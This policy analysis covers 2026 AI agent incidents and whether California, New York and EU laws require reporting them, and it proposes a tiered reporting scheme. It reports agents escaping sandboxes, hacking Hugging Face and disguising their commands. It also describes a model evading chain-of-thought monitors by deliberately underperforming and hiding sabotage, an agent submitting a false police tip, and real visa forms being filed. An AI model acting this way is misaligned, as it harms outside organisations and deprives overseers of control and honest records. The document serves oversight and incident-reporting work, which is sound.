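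OpenAI published no test results to support its claim that these monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the July attack, but its timeline makes the claim plausible. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on July 8 and first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on July 11. The monitors would have had more than three days of forbidden activity to detect, so they could have missed the first two days and still given more than a day's warning.

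Monitors that recognise a familiar attack may not recognise a new one. A fair test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen. OpenAI would also need to publish the number of false alarms, since staff who get too many are likely to start dismissing real ones.

#### Astra's less revealing reasoning

Eight days after announcing this plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits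 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra hides things without being told to. However, the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting a decrease on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which the company ran both with and without an incentive to evade.

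OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, the lower count could mean either that Astra behaved better or that its reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour.

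Later models could be even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's looped Transformer design, which passes internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other developers copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

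If agents' reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will have to rely more on commands and network logs. Monitors should probably judge an agent's actions separately from its reasoning anyway, since the reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 case.

### How long to keep records

Anthropic found its January incident in August, so it would have lost the evidence if it had deleted transcripts after six months. In OpenAI's records, the first known case of an agent writing a file of its own to the package store dates from April 20, 90 days before the alert of July 19. With a 90-day limit, OpenAI would have been deleting its record of that first case on the day it started investigating.

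Keeping everything for a year would cover all the cases described so far, but this is weaker evidence for a one-year limit than it seems, because nobody can find an old incident in a transcript that no longer exists. It makes sense to keep training transcripts longer, for as long as the model, or any later model built on it or trained on its output, is in use. OpenAI used training transcripts to work out how its models had picked up the habit of leaving each other messages, and a later model can inherit such a habit from an earlier one.

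Storing text costs little compared with reading it. At five million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts from July would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the roughly 50 petabytes that OpenAI is now searching would cost about $1 million a month. The search reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, so a month of storage would cost about as much as two days of searching.

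Full copies of the machines that agents used take up far more space than transcripts and logs. A developer could reasonably keep the transcripts and logs for every run and the machine copies only for runs that triggered an alert or produced unusual network traffic.

### Who may read them

Transcripts can contain passwords that agents found, personal information they read and details of how the developer trains its models. A large store of transcripts would be valuable to a thief, so a developer that keeps many of them has to protect them and limit who can read them.

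METR, an evaluator that receives records from AI developers, sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. The highest level covers information about internal incidents, model designs and release dates. The second-highest covers transcripts from private models and any transcripts that include hidden reasoning. METR has good reason to be this careful because it depends on developers' trust. But this means an outsider can learn of an incident without the public becoming any more likely to hear about it.

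Trade secrets can also prevent readers from judging how good the evidence is. Wijk and colleagues first calculated that container resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity, then decided that this figure was too high. OpenAI removed their reasons from the published report to protect its intellectual property, so readers cannot check the lower estimate.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and give to investigators on request. This is a reasonable way to handle sensitive material, because different people need different parts of the record. An affected organisation needs to know quickly which of its systems and data the agent reached, but not the model's reasoning. Investigators also need the reasoning, and can read it on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI. The public doesn't need raw transcripts if it gets the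 dates, the number of runs, the instructions and the outcome.

Digests are much easier to share because nobody can work back from a digest to the text. Each record should include a random number so that nobody can guess a short entry by trial and error. A developer could deposit digests for all its runs with an outside body without revealing secrets, and investigators could later check that the transcripts they received were the originals.

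This can work even when the developer has to delete someone's personal data. The system would take a digest of each record separately and build the chain from the digests. The developer could then delete a record but keep its digest, so investigators could still check the rest of the log and see the gap.

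## What existing law requires developers to report before release

California requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years. It has no such rule for transcripts of test runs, and neither New York nor the European Union expressly requires developers to keep every transcript. A developer could therefore delete the only evidence of an unnoticed incident and still comply with all three laws on advanced AI models.

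California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

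The AI Act deals with incident reporting for these models in a single sentence. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the deadlines and what a report should contain. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety and security chapter for the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, stresses that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

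| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force and enforceable |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
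| Reportable incident | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Training, testing and internal use | Covered, except for deception in tests designed to provoke it | Same | Disputed for models not yet on the market |
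| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services (same 24-hour rule) | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
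| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary for lawmakers, from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | No regular publication |
| Records | Full versions of redacted public documents, for five years | Same | Documentation of serious incidents, for five years under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

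The two states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents. The EU's penalties are much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

All the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the three months during which nobody at Anthropic noticed its April case. New York's reporting period could start earlier than California's, because it can also start when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Lawyers could argue about whether a developer has learned those facts if its on-call engineers know them but its leaders do not.

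### Injury and deception in SB 53

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

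The loss-of-control category comes closest to what happened in the 2026 cases, but it covers only incidents in which somebody gets hurt. The catastrophic harm category sets an even higher bar, because the harm must come from a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm requirement was deliberate. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

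Deception is the only category of reportable incident that does not require harm. The model must deceive its developer, not just an outsider, and must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception for evaluations is narrower than news reports have made it sound. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July. But "this behavior" in the exception most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test encourages agents to get around security, and that an agent cannot always tell the target's security from the developer's. That reply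 is weaker for agents that disguised their own commands.

The law covers models before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer could argue that a model still in training is not a frontier model until it passes that threshold.

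Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the law lists development and use separately, a developer could argue that training and testing count as development and leave them out of the summary.

A developer's own promises may matter more than the definition. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to report more than the law requires and fails to, the attorney general can seek a fine.

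### The EU's exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Taken alone, this exclusion would put most pre-release incidents outside the Act's scope.

Other provisions, however, suggest that the reporting duty also covers incidents before release. Article 55, which contains the duty, also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the models' development. The Act's preamble states that a developer should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and it calls for safety measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

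One way to reconcile these provisions is to treat release as the event that brings a model under the Act. After release, the developer would have to consider risks that arose in development, but it would not have to report on a model it never releases. A broader reading attaches the duties to the company, so a developer that already sells a model with systemic risk would also have to report serious incidents from the development of its other models.

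The narrower reading fits the text better, because a preamble helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. But it has the awkward result that a developer that decides a model is too dangerous to sell would never have to report what the model did during testing.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that escapes from a sandbox onto the internet does not seem to fit this definition, because it is in the real world by accident. A developer that deliberately gives its test agents open internet access would have a harder time relying on the exclusion.

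According to the preamble, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for a commercial product may be essential to that product, and an agent that reads strangers' personal data affects their rights.

The Commission may soon have to choose a reading of the Act. Euronews reported the dispute in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews' report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them.

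### Applying the definitions to four events

New York's law was not in force during any of these events. Its definition matches California's, so it would generally have led to the same answers, with a shorter deadline.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Since nobody is known to have been hurt, only the deception category of reportable incidents could apply.

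Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings about disguised commands and false transcript entries. OpenAI says its monitors' logs were unaffected, but the law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which arguably includes failed attempts.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The attack resembles two kinds of conduct the law lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could point out that the safeguards were off and that it never planned to release the main model. Snow's answer was probably right, though less obviously so than on August 10.

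State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no deception or injury was involved, though lawyers would still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

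In the EU, the case for a report is stronger. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention break-ins, so the attack is reportable only if it counts as serious harm to property or as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Code cannot add a category to the Act, so the Act does not require developers to report a break-in that causes none of the harms it lists.

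The exclusion for testing affects the two models differently. OpenAI's first account called only the research model "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, the exclusion did not cover tests of Sol. Only about 5% of the agents ran on Sol, but they copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The duty to report may therefore have depended on those agents, because OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if all the agents had run on the research model.

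OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, so the Code's five-day reporting period would have ended on July 25. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made its incident public on July 21, so it met the deadline if informing the Commission counted as an initial report.

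#### Anthropic's malicious package

California law did not require Anthropic to report the package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI. The package injured nobody, and it could deceive only outsiders who might install it. The model's claims that it was in a simulation later misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but calling this deception of the developer would require showing that the model used those claims to subvert monitoring, and there is little evidence of that.

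Whether Anthropic had to report the incident under the AI Act depends partly on whether it had already put Mythos 5 on the market when it ran the test. If it had not, the Act's exclusion for testing would probably apply. If it had, a lawyer could call the package a cyberattack, citing the 15 systems that ran it and the security firm's database that the model entered.

Anthropic could argue that the harm was not serious, since PyPI soon removed the package and the affected systems apparently belonged to security firms. The contents of the database would matter most, because access to personal data fits the Act's definition more easily than the installation of the package does.

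Anthropic had identified the incident by July 24, so the Code's five-day deadline, if it applied, would have ended by July 29. Anthropic briefed the Commission before publishing on July 30, but that does not show whether it met the deadline.

#### ROME

The researchers who built ROME published their account of its mining and its outside connection on December 31, 2025, one day before SB 53 took effect. That date alone meant no report was due in California. ROME's developers probably would not have had to report later either, because the model is fairly small and its training almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

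The EU's reporting duty is also limited to models with systemic risk, and ROME is probably too small to qualify. The Commission can designate a model below the usual threshold as having systemic risk, but nothing suggests that it did so here. If a much larger model had done the same thing, lawyers could argue about whether taking over a developer's own processors is serious harm to property, since the definition does not require the property to belong to someone else.

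#### OpenAI's failed attempts in May

On May 8, an agent tried and failed to fetch files through OpenAI's package store. Neither California nor the EU required a report, because nobody was hurt and the EU's definition covers only events that lead to one of the listed harms.

The deception category in California's SB 53 is the only one that might plausibly require a report. The exception for evaluations does not apply because this was a training run, and one could describe tricking the package store as a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. But a single failed attempt to fetch files for a spreadsheet hardly shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The case for reporting is somewhat stronger by the end of May, after other agents had shared information and got onto the internet, although SB 53 does not specify whether a developer should assess such events together.

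According to act legal's summary of the Code of Practice, a report on a serious incident should include patterns from monitoring that may be connected to it, such as data on near misses. The May attempts could therefore have appeared as background in a report on the July attack. But the Code refers to monitoring after a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to include attempts from training.

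### Notices of data breaches

When an agent enters another organisation's systems, older laws on data breaches may also apply. These laws generally require the organisation that held the data, not the intruder, to give notice.

In California, a business must notify residents within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them without authorisation. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who posts such notices online. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the people concerned if they face a high risk, and it must document every breach. Companies listed on US stock exchanges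 must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

Breach-notification duties are broader than SB 53 in one respect, because they apply even when no one is injured. They also give the public more information. KQED reports that California requires hacked companies to reveal what happened but has no such rule for developers whose models do the hacking. However, a public breach notice may not mention an AI agent, since the victim often does not know that one was involved.

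Victims often do not know about the breach. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so they could not have notified anybody until Anthropic contacted them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act require reports to a government, but none expressly requires the developer to tell the affected organisation. If the developer does not tell the victim, the victim's notification deadline may never start.

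Breach laws also leave out many incidents, because an agent that floods a wiki with posts or steals a secret test answer may never access personal data. In Anthropic's January case, the agent read one person's personal information on someone else's machine. Whether the machine's owner had to notify anyone depends on what the information was, where the person lived and how much risk the access created.

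A developer can have its own legal duties once its transcripts contain other people's data. If the GDPR applies, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping that data and has to protect it. It may also have to give notice if its AI agents break into its own systems and reach customers' information. California exempts good-faith access by a company's "employee or agent" from its notice requirement, but that wording was written for people acting on a company's behalf. It is unclear whether a court would extend it to an AI agent that had broken the company's rules.

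### What authorities have published

None of the three authorities appears to have published an incident report or a count under these laws. California exempts reports to OES from public records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive the reports, which may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary and lists no earlier filing.

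That summary may contain very little. The law requires OES to combine and anonymise the incidents it has reviewed, which is difficult when only a few companies train such models. OES may also have no incidents to count, because it decided that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. The state received OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control through the attorney general's investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

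Members of the public can also submit critical safety incidents to OES through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. An affected organisation could use the portal, but OES has to review only developers' reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence for later policy and calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's current definition of an incident serves that aim poorly because it would lead to a report after a disaster but seldom after the failures that might precede one. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

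The European Commission has confirmed individual filings when journalists asked. A spokesperson said in September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about its agents' use of a German wiki, but would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the law required that report. The wiki's moderators had to deal with thousands of edits, but it is not obvious that these caused any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

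In another case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report, although it was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Without the files on both cases, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same test each time.

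The AI Office can require developers to provide information they have not volunteered. It sent its first formal requests on August 29, some about safety, security and the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If an answer is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission has not published the answers, and the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information the Commission obtains.

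An affected organisation has fewer options in the EU than in California. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. If an agent enters a company's systems, that company can write to the AI Office, but it has no formal complaint route under these rules unless it also builds on the model.

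An auditor who can read a developer's internal incident lists could compare them with the developer's reports to see whether it left out incidents it should have reported. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

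The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that withheld an incident from its auditor would not break the law by breaching the accord. But a misleading public statement about its compliance could still violate consumer protection law.

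## How a reporting duty for training and testing could work

US federal agencies have written a definition that would cover most of the 2026 incidents, but it comes with no federal duty to report. On October 16, 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if the agent affects nobody outside the developer.

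A week earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. But it is not a regulator, and no federal law or regulation requires developers to report incidents to the government, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out.

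A legislature creating a binding reporting duty would have to decide what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it contains, how much of it becomes public, who investigates, and what protections or penalties apply to the company that reports. Aviation and cybersecurity regulators have dealt with all of these questions, and some of their answers would suit AI developers.

### How aviation reporting works

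Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for. Analysts with aviation experience read the reports, sometimes phone the senders with questions, and remove names and other identifying details before anything goes into the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

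If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA first ran the reporting system itself, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over in 1976.

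A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage and recordings. The NTSB can subpoena evidence. It lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical staff to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. It publishes its conclusions about the cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

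AI regulators could copy aviation's separation between the people who learn from mistakes and the people who punish them, as well as its use of many short reports and a few deep investigations. Other features fit AI less well. People notice when an aircraft crashes, but a company may not notice for months that an AI agent has accessed its database. NTSB investigators can recover flight recorders themselves, whereas an AI developer holds the transcripts. The protection for pilots who report mistakes works because they fear losing their licences. In AI development, the company has the most to lose from a report, so the law would have to protect the company as well as the employee.

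The NASA system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, each from a person who thought the event worth writing up, but an AI monitor can flag thousands of runs overnight because of one faulty test. EU rules for financial companies handle a similar problem by grouping incidents that share a root cause, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). AI developers could do the same, filing one report per cause that gives the number of runs. But they would need a common counting rule, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of repeated failures as an unsolved problem.

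### How US cyber reporting works

US banks must notify their federal regulator of a serious computer security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule doesn't require a specific form, so an email or a phone call is enough. Companies that provide computer services to banks must also tell affected banks as soon as possible when a serious incident disrupts those services.

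A broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers sectors such as energy and health care. CISA has proposed deadlines of 72 hours for reporting an incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. Companies have to update their reports as they learn more. The government can't take enforcement action based on a report alone, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators or prosecutors. These rules make reporting safer for a company that expects CISA to find out anyway.

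Congress left CISA to define exactly which incidents count. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that there was still no settled definition four years after the law passed. An AI law that left a later rule to define which incidents must be reported could face the same delay.

CIRCIA also requires the organisation that suffers the attack to report it. For AI incidents, the duty to report has to fall on the developer, or on whoever else runs the agent, because the affected organisations often don't notice the incident.

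### Triggers and deadlines

A reporting duty triggered by serious harm, as in existing laws, produces few reports, and they arrive after the damage. A duty triggered by any loss of control also covers sandbox failures that hurt nobody, which made up most of the early warnings of 2026. The federal definition takes this broader approach but leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. Leaving them out makes sense for studying what agents do by themselves, but less sense for the affected organisation, as a security company's co-founder argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A developer may also need weeks to work out whether somebody manipulated its agent, so the duty to report an intrusion shouldn't depend on the answer.

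A reporting duty triggered only by hacking would be too narrow, because it would miss cases such as an agent in a test sending false applications to a government without breaking into anything. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

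Proposed deadlines range from "immediately" to a week. A very short deadline gets the affected organisation a warning while it can still change its passwords, but the first report will be incomplete and partly wrong. The usual solution is a short notice followed by updates. The notice needs to include only the systems reached, the dates, the kind of data involved and a contact. The updates can add the model's instructions, the number of runs and the probable cause.

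The starting point of the deadline matters at least as much as its length. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. According to TechRadar, nobody detected it for 72 days, so a 72-hour deadline that started on detection would have expired 75 days after the tip.

### Recipients, publication and investigators

Reports can go to an enforcement agency, a technical body or other developers. An enforcement agency can act on reports, but companies will have their lawyers write them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement may help their security teams, but it doesn't help the affected organisations or the public.

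A technical body without enforcement powers comes closest to NASA's role. The obvious US candidate is NIST's AI testing centre, CAISSI, which already accepts voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. OpenAI's search of its old records costs more than $500,000 a day, so CAISSI's annual budget would cover at most a month of it. With that budget, CAISSI could receive and compare reports, but it couldn't check many of them.

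The same body could also take confidential reports from individual employees, as NASA does. The team at OpenAI that saw agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 could have used such a channel.

NASA removes names from flight safety reports before publishing them, which works because thousands of flights resemble each other. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an anonymous account would either be easy to trace or contain almost no information. Notices that name the company are more honest, with technical details held back until someone has fixed the flaw. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal practices recommend public sharing "as early as feasible", which leaves the timing to the developer.

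Few incidents would justify an investigation on the NTSB's scale. For those that do, investigators need a legal right of access to the transcripts, staff and models, and enough computing power to rerun what happened. METR asked for much of this access in July, but the developer can refuse under a voluntary arrangement. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reporting combined with the power to investigate serious incidents.

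### An illustrative scheme with three levels

The scheme below combines these choices. The deadlines are illustrative, and "discovery" means that any employee has good reason to believe the event happened.

| | Effect on outsiders | Breached sandbox | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent gets non-public data, uses someone's credentials without permission, submits or changes something, or disrupts a service outside its task | An agent gets past a sandbox or disables a control, with no known outside effect | An attempt at either that fails |
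| Report due | 72 hours after discovery | 30 days after discovery | 30 days after the end of each quarter |
| Recipient | The affected organisation and the technical body | The technical body | The technical body |
| What the public sees | A named notice within 14 days of discovery | A named notice at the same time as the report | Counts, with the number of runs |

Four events from 2026 show how much difference this would have made:

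| Event | What happened in practice | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on September 10. The public learned on September 24. | The government hears by September 3 at the latest. The public hears 10 to 40 days earlier. |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The press reported it on October 9. | The police hear by about October 1. The public need not hear any earlier. |
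| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package store, May 26 | An internal team noticed at around that time. The public learned on August 5. | The public hears by about June 25, roughly six weeks earlier. |
| An OpenAI agent fails to fetch files through the same store, May 8 | OpenAI does not indicate that anyone noticed at the time. It described the attempt in August. | The attempt adds one to a total published by July 30, if anyone notices it. |

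The package store case is the best argument for the scheme. A notice on June 25 would have come 16 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the technical body could have asked whether the tests were still running. A security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the store but did not add monitoring. A compulsory report might not have changed that, but OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents could reach and what it was doing about it.

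This benefit depends on how the law defines discovery. If the 30 days had started only when security staff traced the network scanning on June 27, the report would have been due on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended. A law that starts the 30 days when any employee knows of the incident gives companies a strong reason to make sure warnings reach senior staff.

A reporting duty would have done almost nothing to make the Philadelphia case public sooner, because nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. Reporting the failed attempt in May would also have added little, because the public can learn nothing from a single near miss. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that even a large total means little without the number of runs. Developers should also break the run counts down by type of work and by whether the agents could reach the internet,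 so that uneventful runs in one category do not hide a high incident rate in another.

### Who has proposed what

OpenAI's position became more demanding over the summer. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company's June blueprint included reporting of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and no blanket legal immunity, in exchange for federal law replacing state laws on frontier safety. An article reposted on longform.social says the reporting proposal covered incidents with deployed models, which would have left out most of the events in OpenAI's own test runs.

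On September 9, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), the company wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, clear incident reporting, mandatory monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The notice requirement would apply to a breached sandbox even if nobody outside was hurt. The Next Web objects that large developers already do everything on the list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. That concern is fair for audits and staffing but less convincing for reporting, since a small developer with few incidents has few reports to write, and a law can exempt companies whose models are not very capable.

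Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Department of Commerce and require updates later. For the most serious cases, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the incidents that trigger a report, which include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights, and certain dangerous capabilities. These could easily occur before release. But the list does not include an agent entering another organisation's systems, so the Medicare case would qualify only if the agent had also evaded oversight or revealed a listed capability.

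The FRONTIER Act, which came out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine incident reports with reviews by independent verification organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

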